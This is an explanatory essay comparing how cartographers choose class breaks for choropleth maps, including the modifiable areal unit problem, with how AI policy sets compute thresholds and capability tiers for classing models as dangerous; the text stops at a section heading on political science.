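# How the choice of cut-points in AI compute thresholds and capability levels changes which systems are classed as dangerous

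## What do map classes and AI risk tiers have in common?

Governments and AI companies sort AI models into risk tiers, ordered classes that determine which safety duties a developer has to meet. They base the tiers on something that varies by degree, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the model's skill at breaking into computers. A legislator or company chooses a cut-point, and models above it get more scrutiny than models below it. Where to put cut-points is a fairly new question in AI policy, but cartographers have worked for decades on a question of the same form, which is how to turn a column of numbers into a handful of shades on a map. Some of what they learned may help with AI tiers, to the extent that the two problems are alike.

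### Continuous measurements, cut-points and classes

A choropleth map shades each area according to the class its value falls in. *Statistical Mapping (Enumeration, Normalization, Classification)* (Foster, 2019) uses the example of the share of residents over 25 with at least a bachelor's degree in each of Wisconsin's 72 counties, which ranges from 10 to 50 percent. This share is a continuous measurement, and one more graduate changes it only slightly.

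Readers would struggle to tell dozens of shades apart, so the map-maker picks a small number of classes and the values that separate them. These values are cut-points, which map-makers call class breaks. Cut-points at 20, 30 and 40 percent give the Wisconsin map four classes, each with its own shade.

If three counties have shares of 19, 21 and 29 percent, the first two get different shades and the last two get the same one. The map hides the eight-point gap but makes the two-point gap look like a difference in kind. A readable map has to lose some detail in this way, but the map-maker chooses where, and Foster warns that changing the classification scheme can alter a map's message entirely. *GeoLinter* (2023), which describes a tool for checking choropleth maps, calls the dispute over which method to use a "decades-long debate".

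A map-maker has a measure *x* and cut-points c₁ < c₂ < … < cₙ. These *n* cut-points divide the values of *x* into *n* + 1 classes, and every case in a class gets the same label. The map-maker also has to decide which class includes a value exactly on a cut-point, such as a county at exactly 20 percent when 20 is a cut-point.

### Training compute

The most common measure in AI law is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model consists largely of numerical values called parameters. Training uses a great deal of data to adjust these values repeatedly, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values.

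FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a defence of compute as a first filter for regulators, gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 chips for a week, or 5,300 chips for ten weeks. Real runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely work at full speed.

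People read this scale in powers of ten because the quantities on it have grown so fast. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. On a one-metre linear axis ending at the largest run, a run one ten-thousandth the size would sit a tenth of a millimetre from zero. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten, or order of magnitude, the same length. Fivefold growth covers about 0.7 of an order of magnitude a year, so the largest runs grow tenfold roughly every 17 months.

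Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The American Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Together, these thresholds divide models into three classes. Epoch AI estimates that Pangu Ultra took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵. Both fall in the middle class, although GPT-4.5 took nearly six times as much compute. A model with a fifth less compute than Pangu Ultra would fall in the class below. The counties at 19, 21 and 29 percent show the same pattern.

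### Capability levels

The safety frameworks that AI companies publish focus mostly on what a finished model can do, rather than on the compute used to train it. They define capability levels, which are degrees of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists capability thresholds among the components common to twelve developers' policies.

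OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, calls for safeguards before deployment if a model has High capability, and during development as well if it has Critical capability. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the model as Critical, the first to receive that label.

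That definition contains no number. The ability comes in degrees, since a model can break into more or fewer systems, with more or less human help, but the cut-point is defined by words such as "many" and "hardened". Evaluators have to decide which test results meet that description. So a capability level divides a continuum, but much less precisely than a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP does.

### The shared structure

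All three cases have a measure, a set of cut-points and a label.

| | Choropleth map | Compute threshold | Capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of adults with a degree | Training compute | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Unit measured | County | Model | Model |
| Cut-points | 20, 30 and 40 percent | 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU | Written descriptions |
| Label | A shade | "Systemic risk" | "High" or "Critical" |
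| Consequence | An impression in the reader's mind | Notification, testing and security duties | Safeguards before release or during development |

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives the entities that surpass it more scrutiny than the rest. A map-maker could use almost the same definition. They also concede that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds set discrete boundaries.

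LawAI, a legal research group, made the same concession in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), observing that there is usually no clear shift in category at "some talismanic number". Governments in every field draw lines anyway. American law treats a bank with $250 billion in assets as systemically important, although nobody thinks a bank with $249 billion is a different sort of institution. This seems a fair answer to anyone who objects to thresholds as such, but when there is no natural break, whoever picks the number has to give a reason for it. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that thresholds need a justification, but did not agree on what it would look like.

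### Three separate choices

Arguments about thresholds often run together the choice of measure, the choice of unit and the choice of cut-point.

The measure is the quantity that the cut-points divide. A map of the *number* of graduates in each Wisconsin county would mostly show which counties have the most people, so Foster recommends rates or densities for this kind of data. Possible measures in AI policy include compute, capability and estimated risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that thresholds on these measures have different functions and cannot replace one another. Compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with a model's loss (its error at the task it trains on), loss with capability, and capability with risk, each imperfectly. Measures closer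 to harm have the drawback of being available later. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can evaluate a model's abilities only once the model exists and observe its effects on the public only after release.

The unit is the thing that receives a value. The same people can be grouped by ZIP code or by census tract, and the two maps may look quite different. Geographers call this dependence the modifiable areal unit problem, or MAUP. *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, in the GIS&T Body of Knowledge, separates the effect of using larger or smaller units from the effect of redrawing the boundaries while their number stays the same. AI policy also has a dispute about units. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models.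 This choice can change what crosses a threshold even when the measure and the cut-point stay the same. If a company trains two models with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, both models fall below a threshold of 10²⁵, but the company's total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ exceeds it.

The cut-point is what remains to choose once the measure and the unit are in place: 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, 20 percent or 25.

Distinguishing the choices of measure, unit and cut-point is useful because an objection to one rarely applies to the others. Anyone who thinks compute is a poor guide to danger is objecting to the measure, and raising the threshold tenfold will not resolve that objection. In cartography, research on classification methods addresses cut-points, while research on the modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP) addresses units. Neither can show whether compute tracks danger, which is a question about AI.

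No published work appears to apply map classification or the MAUP to AI thresholds. The MAUP has been studied outside geography, and *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* (Lee, Rogers and Soifer, 2025) examines it in that field. The closest work involving AI, *Do Maps Still Matter for Machines* (2026), tests how well AI models read choropleth maps and reports that moderate changes in the classification have only a limited influence on a model's spatial reasoning. The comparison made here between map classes and risk tiers is therefore a new argument, drawn from two separate literatures, that specialists in neither field have yet checked.

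### Where maps and tiers differ

A map class describes data, whereas an AI risk tier also carries duties. A county in the wrong class gives the reader a slightly wrong idea of the area, but if a model is in the wrong tier, its developer may skip a test that would have caught something dangerous, or pay for safeguards the model never needed. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, make advance commitment part of the definition of a tier, so each tier specifies which responses apply to the systems in it. A cartographer can therefore judge cut-points by how faithfully the classes reproduce the data, but a regulator has to weigh the consequences of each kind of mistake, and cut-points that fit the data well may still do badly by that standard.

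Map-makers and legislators also differ in when they choose their cut-points. Foster had all 72 Wisconsin values before placing any breaks, whereas legislators set a number for models that nobody has trained yet. If the largest training run grows fivefold each year, a threshold set equal to it will be a fifth of the largest run after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. The difference is smaller for "unique" breaks, which Foster includes among the map-maker's options. These come from outside the dataset, for example from a policy review that singles out 15, 20 and 25 percent as important. A legal threshold is much closer to these than to breaks fitted to the data. A legislature could also adopt a frontier-relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run to date, and this would bring AI law nearer to ordinary cartographic practice.

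Unlike the counties on a map, AI developers can react to where the cut-points are set. They plan their compute before training, so they know early whether a model will exceed a threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a position paper from an AI developer, warns that thresholds could give companies an incentive to game them. Heim and Koessler think compute is fairly hard to game, because a developer who trains with less compute and the same methods gets a weaker, and presumably less dangerous, model. But this argument depends on the methods staying the same. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and they advise regulators not to count the compute used for those improvements. A developer near the threshold could therefore shift effort from the main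 training run to these later improvements.

The last difference is the number of classes. A map may have five, whose shades the reader compares all at once, whereas a duty either applies or does not. Caputo and colleagues sketch a scheme with four tiers ("acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable"), which works more like three switches, each with its own consequences, than like a four-shade map. Map-makers can accept a poorly placed break in one part of the range if the classes as a whole represent the data well. Regulators cannot offset errors in this way, since a well-placed line between "dangerous" and "unacceptable" does not help with a model that wrongly falls below the line between "acceptable" and "risky". Map-makers can also leave the data unclassed and let the shade deepen smoothly with the value. A few obligations, such as a fee or the number of hours of testing, could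 scale in the same way, but a duty to notify the regulator could not.

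## How do different map classification methods group the same data?

Two map-makers can use the same measure, units and number of classes and still draw very different maps, because they can place the cut-points by different rules. *Exploropleth* (Narechania, Endert and Andris, 2025) presents a web tool that shows the same data under sixteen methods at once, and argues that no single method is ideal. Four of these methods show why: equal intervals, quantiles, natural breaks and geometric intervals.

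### Nine areas in three classes

Suppose a map will sort nine areas into three classes by population density, and the areas have 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 20, 22 and 60 people per hectare. Six of the areas are sparsely populated, two are fairly dense and one is a city.

**Equal intervals** divide the range of values into classes of the same width. The range here is 60 − 1 = 59, so each class is about 19.7 wide and the cut-points fall at 20.7 and 40.3. The lowest class contains seven areas, the middle class contains only the area at 22, and the top class contains only the area at 60. The calculation uses only the smallest and largest values, so it can leave a class empty. If the value of 22 were 19 instead, the middle class would be empty.

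**Quantiles** put the same number of areas in each class. The map-maker sorts the values and groups them in threes, which gives classes of 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 20, 22 and 60. The University of Redlands textbook chapter *Data Classification* warns that areas in the same class can have very different values, while areas with similar values can end up in different classes. Both happen here, since the areas at 20 and 60 are in the same class while those at 3 and 4 are in different ones.

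**Natural breaks** are the cut-points that make the values within each class differ as little as possible. In this example they fall in the two widest gaps, between 6 and 20 and between 22 and 60. Map-makers were looking for gaps by eye in the 1940s, according to *Head/tail Breaks* (Jiang, 2012). The cartographer George Jenks turned the idea into a numerical procedure in 1967, similar to one that Fisher had published in 1958. Jenks's procedure starts with any set of classes and moves one value at a time from the class with the largest deviations to the class with the smallest, until the total deviation stops falling.

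**Geometric intervals** make each cut-point a fixed multiple of the one before. With three classes and a largest value 60 times the smallest, the multiple is the cube root of 60, about 3.9. The cut-points are 3.9 and 15.3, which happen to produce the same groups as quantiles. According to *Visualising population distribution with choropleth maps* (Snyman and Coetzee, 2025), the version in the mapping program ArcGIS also tries to balance the number of areas per class, while QGIS has a logarithmic method with cut-points such as 10, 100 and 1,000. The compute thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP are spaced the same way as the QGIS cut-points.

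| Method | Lowest class | Middle class | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal intervals | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 20 | 22 | 60 |
| Quantiles | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 20, 22, 60 |
| Natural breaks | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20, 22 | 60 |
| Geometric intervals | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 20, 22, 60 |

The area with a value of 20 is in the lowest class under equal intervals, the middle class under natural breaks and the top class under quantiles, even though its value doesn't change.

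These groupings are a small part of what is possible. Nine different values in order have eight gaps between them, and three classes need two cut-points, so there are 28 ways to choose the gaps. Cromley and Mrozinski, in *An Evaluation of Classification Schemes*, give the general formula for cutting *N* distinct values into *p* classes:

(N − 1)! / ((N − p)! (p − 1)!)

With 327 values and five classes, the formula gives about 462 million groupings, but a computer can find the best one without trying them all. Cromley and Mrozinski describe a method that treats every possible class, meaning every unbroken run of sorted values, as a link in a chain and gives each link a score. For 327 values there are only 53,628 links, and the program finds the lowest-scoring chain of five that covers all the data. The result depends on what the score measures, so the same program can produce natural breaks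 or a quite different grouping.

### How much the choice matters with real data

The problem also appears in maps of real data, though the nine invented numbers could exaggerate it. Holt (2007), in *The Topography of Poverty in the United States*, mapped the same poverty rates for 3,139 American counties several times, using different classification methods. Three of the maps had five classes.

| | Natural breaks | Quantiles | Geometric intervals |
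|---|---|---|---|
| Counties in each class, lowest to highest | 885, 1,068, 723, 362, 101 | 630, 629, 627, 628, 625 | 321, 803, 1,300, 650, 65 |
| Poverty rate where the top class starts | 28.97% | 18.89% | 31.65% |
| Class of a county with 20% poverty | Third | Fifth | Fourth |

The worst-off class has 65 counties on one map and 625 on another. Severe poverty appears to cover much of the South on the quantile map and to be rare on the geometric one, though neither map contains an error. Holt concludes that such maps can mislead, deliberately or by accident, when readers do not know how the cartographer chose the cut-points.

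The choice of method affects some areas' classes much more than others. Narechania and colleagues tracked each American county's life expectancy class across eight methods, all with six classes. Oglala Lakota County in South Dakota, which has the lowest life expectancy in the country at 62.4 years, is one of the most consistent and stays in the lowest class. Scott County in Kansas, at 80.9 years, appears in the second, fourth, fifth and sixth classes depending on the method. An earlier paper, *Resiliency* (Narechania, Endert and Andris, 2023), proposed putting each area in the class that most methods agree on and mapping how strong the agreement is. In its example of fertility rates in India, Bihar is in the top class under all eight methods, while Madhya Pradesh's class varies considerably.

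The consensus class can be wrong if most of the methods behind it share a fault. The measure of agreement seems more useful, because it shows which cases are classed by the data and which by the map-maker's choice of method. Anyone drawing up risk tiers could run the same check on a list of AI models.

A case can also change class because other values in the data change. If a tenth area with a value of 600 is added to the nine above, natural breaks put 600 in the top class, 60 in the middle and everything else in the lowest. The areas at 20 and 22 drop a class although their own values haven't changed. Equal intervals put all nine original areas in the lowest class and leave the middle class empty. Similarly, one very large training run can lower the class of every model below it if the threshold is defined relative to the frontier, but not if the law sets it as a fixed number.

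Map-makers can use this freedom to mislead. Kelly (2017), in *Review of Unclassed Choropleth Mapping*, describes how Mark Monmonier, who wrote *How to Lie with Maps*, showed that a map-maker could make American birth rates look too high or too low by manipulating the class breaks. One of the sixteen mapping professionals whom Narechania and colleagues interviewed for *Exploropleth* described a client who sent back a draft because three districts did not stand out. The client wanted new breaks that would turn them bright red, so that people would think the problem was there.

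Mapmakers usually choose a classification method out of habit or convenience, without intending to mislead. The interviewees most often used breaks at round numbers or breaks they had set by hand. One used the ArcGIS default, which is natural breaks. Another said that an annual report kept the same method every year whatever the new data looked like, which lets readers compare one year with the next. Monmonier found in 1982 that round numbers are easy to read and remember but limit how well an optimising procedure can fit the data. Legislators make the same trade-off when they set a compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

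### Goodness of variance fit

Natural breaks have a statistical argument behind them, which is that they lose the least information. To make this precise, take each value's distance from the overall mean, square it and add up the results. This is the total sum of squares. Then do the same within each class, using the class's own mean, and add the classes together. Goodness of variance fit compares the two:

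GVF = 1 − (within-class sum of squares / total sum of squares)

GVF ranges from 0, when the classes explain none of the variation, to 1, when every value equals the mean of its class.

The nine values have a mean of 13.7 and a total sum of squares of 2,894. Natural breaks produce classes with means of 3.5, 21 and 60. The sums of squares within those classes are 17.5, 2 and 0, which total 19.5 and give a GVF of about 0.99. Under equal intervals, the crowded lowest class has a sum of squares of 250.9 and the other two have 0, so the GVF is 0.91. Quantiles give the lowest GVF, 0.65, because although the two lower classes have sums of squares of only 2 each, the top class groups 60 with 20 and 22 and has a sum of squares of 1,016.

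Quantiles also score worse on real data. *Against the ‘How to Lie with Data’ Classification*, an article in the surveying magazine GIM International, reports scores of 0.77 for equal intervals and 0.58 for quantiles on maps of the share of each American state covered by water. On German rainfall data, natural breaks score best for similarity within classes and quantiles worst.

Natural breaks are by definition the cut-points with the highest GVF, so their top score here doesn't show that they are the better method. GVF measures only how far the other methods fall short on this one criterion, and the choice of that criterion still needs a defence.

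A poor map can also have a high GVF. The area at 60 alone accounts for about three quarters of the total sum of squares, so a map with only two classes, 60 and everything else, would score 0.83. This is why equal intervals score 0.91 even though they give seven of the nine areas the same shade. GVF can't determine how many classes to use, because more classes allow a better fit, and it reaches exactly 1 when every value has its own class. It also treats each value as exact, which is a poor assumption for estimates such as the training compute of many AI models.

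### Skewed data and logarithms

The geographer I. S. Evans wrote in 1977 that "different frequency distributions suggest different class interval systems" (quoted in Snyman and Coetzee). Cromley and Mrozinski tested how much the distribution matters. They replaced the real cancer mortality rates for 327 West German districts with sets of artificial values, which kept the districts in the same rank order and changed only the spacing between values. For each set, they computed natural breaks for five classes.

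| Spacing of the values | Districts in each class, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Even | 66, 65, 65, 65, 66 |
| Moderately skewed (arithmetic progression) | 119, 67, 53, 46, 42 |
| Strongly skewed (geometric progression) | 211, 50, 29, 21, 16 |

When the values are evenly spaced, natural breaks, quantiles and equal intervals all produce the same classes. When the values follow a geometric progression, nearly two thirds of the districts fall into the lowest class.

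This happens because the procedure squares the differences between values. The geometric series runs from 100 to 100,000, and each value is about 2 percent larger than the one before, so neighbouring values differ by about 2 at the bottom and about 2,000 at the top. Once squared, the difference at the top counts for nearly a million times as much as the one at the bottom. The procedure can therefore reduce the total of squared differences within classes far more by splitting up large values than small ones, which moves the cut-points towards the top of the range. The lowest class ends up covering everything from 100 to about 8,560, an 86-fold range, while the largest value in the top class is less than 1.4 times the smallest.

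Equal intervals would divide the districts even more unevenly. Each class would be 19,980 wide, and 251 of the 327 districts would fall in the lowest. Snyman and Coetzee left equal intervals out of their own test for this reason, since their South African population data are heavily skewed.

Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal distances. A geometric progression becomes evenly spaced, so natural breaks on the logarithms would again put 65 or 66 districts in each class. Equal intervals on the logarithms are the same as geometric intervals on the original values. Quantile classes stay the same, because taking logarithms does not change the order of the values.

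Taking logarithms changes which grouping of the nine areas scores best. On the raw values, the equal-interval, quantile and natural-break groupings had GVFs of 0.91, 0.65 and 0.99. On the logarithms, the same groupings score 0.61, 0.89 and 0.84, which moves quantiles from last to first. The best possible grouping on the logarithms scores 0.91. It puts 1 and 2 in the lowest class, 3 to 6 in the middle, and 20, 22 and 60 at the top, so the top class of the "natural" classification grows from one area to three.

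Making the values in each class as similar as possible requires first deciding what counts as similar, a choice that can't be determined from the data. Raw values are right if a difference of ten units means the same anywhere on the scale, and logarithms are right if a doubling does. People who work with training compute have mostly chosen logarithms already by counting in powers of ten.

Jiang's head/tail method is another way to classify heavy-tailed data, which have many small values and a few enormous ones. It splits the data at the mean, then splits the values above the mean at their own mean, and repeats this until the remaining values are no longer heavy-tailed. For 5,242 American cities of more than 8,000 people, it cuts at populations of 54,353, 268,370 and 1,111,291, which gives classes of 4,498, 623, 103 and 18 cities. The mapmaker doesn't have to choose the number of classes in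 advance. Each class is much smaller than the one below it, and Jiang thinks a map of such data should show this hierarchy, which he argues natural breaks hide.

The teaching literature disagrees about whether natural breaks suit skewed data. The University of Redlands recommends them for data that are unevenly distributed but do not lean towards one end, while Snyman and Coetzee pass on the advice that they work well when data are skewed. They may just want different things from the map. On skewed data, natural breaks tend to separate a few extreme cases well but distinguish poorly among the ordinary ones. Jiang's method does not fully avoid this problem, since it produces exactly the same classes as natural breaks on the nine areas.

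### Which method helps people read the map

GVF measures how well the classes fit the data, but not how well people can read the map. In *Evaluation of methods for classifying epidemiological data on choropleth maps in series*, Brewer and Pickle (2002) tested map reading with 56 subjects and nine series of American mortality maps. They compared seven classification methods: quantiles, natural breaks, minimum boundary error, a hybrid form of equal intervals, standard deviations, box plots and shared area. Subjects answered questions about single areas, regions and whole maps, some of which required comparing maps within a series.

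Brewer and Pickle found that people read maps most accurately when the data were classed by quantiles or minimum boundary error. Natural breaks and the hybrid equal intervals method produced responses less than 70 percent as accurate as those for quantiles. For general map reading, careful optimisation seemed to offer no benefit over the simpler quantile method. Using the same legend across a series, where possible, improved accuracy in comparing maps by about 28 percent, which suggests that consistency between maps can matter as much as how well the classes fit each map's data.

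Minimum boundary error is also an optimising method, so the experiment does not show that optimisation is useless. Natural breaks minimises differences within each class, while minimum boundary error minimises differences between *neighbouring* areas in the same class, so that the visible edges on the map fall where the values jump. Cromley and Mrozinski found that skew affected minimum boundary error much less. With the geometric progression, it put 138 or 145 districts in the lowest class, depending on how the values were arranged on the map, while natural breaks put 211 there. Minimum boundary error was one of the two best methods for readers, but it has no obvious counterpart for risk tiers because AI models do not border one another.

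Cromley and Mrozinski state that quantiles generally represent the data worse than other methods on most statistical properties, and an earlier study by Cromley and Cromley found that they also showed spatial patterns worse than minimum boundary error did. Readers in Brewer and Pickle's experiment still did well with quantiles, probably because the top shade on a five-class quantile map always means "the highest fifth". That meaning is easy to grasp and carries over from one map to the next, which GVF doesn't measure.

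A later experiment found the same order but a much smaller gap. Snyman and Coetzee asked 107 students to find dense and sparse areas on maps of four South African municipalities, and to choose sites for new service centres. The students were right 92 percent of the time with quantiles, 91 percent with natural breaks, 89 percent with geometric intervals and 87 percent with a logarithmic scale. They did better with quantiles than with natural breaks in Buffalo City (93 percent to 86), but worse in Tshwane (90 percent to 94). Because scores were high and the better method varied by municipality, the one-point overall difference is weak evidence for preferring quantiles to natural breaks.

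The best method depends on what the map is for. The GIM International article compares two maps of the same data about water in American states. Equal intervals beat quantiles on GVF, but quantiles score 0.77 for visual balance, which measures how evenly the classes share the map's area, and equal intervals score only 0.22. In 17 states, the value is higher or lower than in every neighbouring state. Quantiles keep 65 percent of these states distinct from their surroundings, compared with 29 percent for equal intervals. Equal intervals are therefore the better choice for an analyst who wants to lose as little numerical detail as possible, and quantiles for an official looking for local trouble spots.

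Knowing a map's purpose may not be enough to choose a classification method in advance. In *Dot map cartograms for detection of infectious disease outbreaks*, Soetens, Hahné and Wallinga (2017) mapped whooping cough in Germany using two classification methods, natural breaks and quantiles, and two sizes of spatial unit, and the maps varied greatly. One showed the same areas of high incidence as a map that needed no classes, but the researchers saw no way to tell beforehand which combination of method and unit size would give the "right" result. A regulator choosing between tier schemes has the same difficulty, and has no class-free map of danger to check the result against.

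### Tobler's proposal to drop the classes

If every classification distorts the data, one option is to map the data without classes. The earliest choropleth map, Charles Dupin's of 1826, had none, according to the blog post *classed cartograms* (2009), and the first known map with class limits in its legend is a Prussian one from 1828. Classes then became normal because engravers could not control the darkness of many different tones.

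By 1973 that reason no longer applied. The geographer Waldo Tobler used a computer-driven plotter to shade each area with crossed lines whose density was proportional to its value. His method had no cut-points to choose or manipulate. Michael Dobson objected that so much detail would overload readers, and that a map with classes would communicate more simply and efficiently.

Muller's *Statistical Accuracy and Map Enhancement in Choroplethic Mapping* compared unclassed maps of seventeen variables for 22 areas of France with maps using every number of classes from two to ten. Average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46 with two classes to 0.84 with five and 0.96 with ten, so most of the gain came by five classes. Classes also increased the contrast between neighbouring areas, which averaged 0.29 on the five-class maps and 0.15 on the unclassed ones. Muller suggested four or five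 classes as a compromise.

His maps also show that the number of classes can matter as much as the method. One variable had fairly even values apart from a single extreme one. With two classes, sixteen areas fell in the top class and appeared in black, but with three classes only one did.

Tests on readers gave conflicting results. According to Kelly, Michael Peterson found in 1979 that people understood the values of individual areas better on an unclassed map. But Mak and Coulson found in 1991, as Cromley and Mrozinski report, that people estimated values significantly better from maps with Jenks's natural breaks than from unclassed ones, and picked out regions about equally well on both. The results may differ because the studies used different maps. Peterson compared his unclassed map with a classed one in the same crossed-line shading, while Mak and Coulson used optimised classes on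 computer-generated maps. Mak and Coulson's result at least shows that well-chosen classes need not make readers worse at judging values, even though classing discards information.

Readers may also create their own classes when a map has none. In a 1979 study by Muller, people could mentally sort the areas of an unclassed map into low, medium and high. This weakens Dobson's worry about overload, but it also weakens the case for unclassed maps, since each reader could set the boundaries between classes differently.

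Map-makers have good reason to stop at five or six classes, because readers struggle to tell more shades apart. In *Choropleth Maps on High Resolution CRTs*, Gilmartin and Shelton (1990) found that people matched an area to its class correctly 91.9 percent of the time with four classes and only 68.2 percent with eight. This visual limit does not apply to AI risk tiers, whose labels are words in a statute or company policy. A scheme with eight tiers would have to be judged on whether developers and regulators could tell the duties apart.

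## What is the modifiable areal unit problem, and does it arise when AI compute is counted?

The modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP) arises because the boundaries of the areas on a map could have been drawn differently, which would change the values that a classification method then groups. Something similar might happen when AI compute is counted, because it isn't obvious where one model ends and the next begins. A developer may train a model, train it further, make smaller copies and release several versions, and the compute total depends on which of these steps are counted together.

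### The scale effect and the zoning effect

Suppose a town has four neighbourhoods arranged in a square, with workforces of equal size. Unemployment is 4 percent in the north-west, 6 in the north-east, 14 in the south-west and 16 in the south-east. A map with a cut-point at 12 percent puts the two southern neighbourhoods in the high class.

The town then publishes figures for two larger districts instead of four small ones. If it joins the neighbourhoods into a north and a south, the rates are 5 and 15 percent, and the south is in the high class. If it joins them into a west and an east, the rates are 9 and 11 percent, and neither district is in the high class. A single figure for the whole town would be 10 percent. The same people are unemployed in each case, and the cut-point is still 12 percent.

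The scale effect is the change that comes from using fewer, larger units. The zoning effect is the difference between the north–south map and the west–east map, which have the same number of districts but different boundaries. Wong, in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (2004), traces both to averaging. Neighbouring areas have different values, and a joint figure hides the difference. Joining them would change nothing if their values were identical.

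Wong shows both effects with census data for Washington, D.C., which has 433 block groups nested inside 188 census tracts, as well as 27 ZIP code areas. The average non-white share is 72 percent across both block groups and tracts but 56 percent across ZIP codes, compared with 69 percent for the city as a whole. These averages weight every unit equally, so a thinly populated ZIP code counts as much as a crowded one.

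Changing a map's units while keeping its class breaks fixed can change the map considerably. In *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data*, Openshaw and Alvanides mapped unemployment in Leeds and Bradford for 2,315 small census districts and then for the 63 wards that contain them. Some pockets of high unemployment no longer showed up on the ward map, while other places seemed to have more unemployment than before. They then built 63 new zones, the same number as the wards, with roughly equal numbers of people in or seeking work. One or two new areas of high unemployment appeared.

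### Regrouping the counties of Iowa

The MAUP distorts results more when researchers study how two things vary together. They usually measure this with the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. In 1934, Gehlke and Biehl found that the correlation between juvenile delinquency and rents strengthened from −0.50 to −0.76 as they merged census tracts into larger areas.

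Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor named the problem in their 1979 paper *A Million or so Correlation Coefficients*. Across Iowa's 99 counties, they found a correlation of 0.3466 between the Republican share of the 1968 presidential vote and the share of residents over 65. They then merged the counties into larger zones in thousands of ways and recalculated the correlation each time. They reported that, for many numbers of zones, it could in theory lie anywhere from −0.999 to 0.999. Even with 72 zones, which keep most of the counties' detail, some groupings gave −0.579 and others gave 0.927. Someone choosing the boundaries could therefore have made older areas appear either more or less Republican.

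A re-run published in April 2026 used votes from the same election and the share of residents over 60. Its county-level correlation was 0.22. To save computing time, the original had averaged the percentages of the counties in each zone, as though every county had the same population. The re-run added up the votes and residents in each zone, which is the proper way to find a zone's percentage.

To make six zones, the program picks six counties at random as seeds. It then chooses a seed at random, adds a random unassigned neighbouring county to that seed's zone, and repeats this until every county has a zone. In the re-run, the program did this 1,000 times for each number of zones.

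| Number of zones | Lowest correlation | Mean | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.363 | 0.590 | 0.990 |
| 12 | −0.184 | 0.451 | 0.842 |
| 24 | −0.015 | 0.349 | 0.732 |
| 48 | 0.044 | 0.285 | 0.501 |
| 72 | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.409 |
| 98 | 0.183 | 0.221 | 0.253 |

The mean column shows the scale effect, since the average correlation rises from 0.22 to 0.59 as the zones get fewer and larger. The gap between the lowest and highest figures in each row shows the zoning effect. With six zones, the same votes and residents produce correlations from moderately negative to almost perfectly positive.

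At 72 zones, the re-run's range is much narrower than the one Openshaw and Taylor reported. The data differ, but a more likely reason is that random draws rarely produce the extreme groupings that a deliberate search can find. Politicians who gerrymander electoral districts also rely on being able to choose how areas are grouped.

Real districts can be as misleading as random ones. When the re-run grouped the counties by congressional district, the correlation was 0.819. This figure is approximate because the program counted a county in every district it touched. A researcher who had only district data would probably conclude that age and Republican voting were closely related in Iowa, though the county data give little support for that.

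To see why merging can raise a correlation, it helps to look at the formula:

r = covariance of x and y / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

Merging removes the variation inside each zone and keeps only the variation between zones. Goodness of variance fit splits the variation in map classes the same way, into within-group and between-group sums of squares. Merging shrinks the standard deviations of both variables, and usually their covariance too. The correlation rises if the covariance shrinks by a smaller factor than the product of the standard deviations, and falls if it shrinks by a larger factor.

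The rise in the Iowa averages is therefore not a general rule. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* tested this with artificial data laid out on the map of Iowa, with the correlation set to the original 0.3466. It reports one pair of variables chosen because its results were among the most extreme. With 45 zones, that pair's correlations averaged 0.32 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. With 10 zones, they averaged 0.22 and ranged from −0.76 to 0.90. The widening seems dependable, but whether the average rises or falls depends on how the values are arranged on the map.

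Like Openshaw and Taylor, the 2026 re-run found no clear relationship between how much variation a grouping discarded and how much it distorted the correlation. Groupings that discarded similar amounts of variation still gave very different correlations, so an analyst cannot rely on limiting the distortion by choosing zones that lose little variation.

### How political scientists handle the problem

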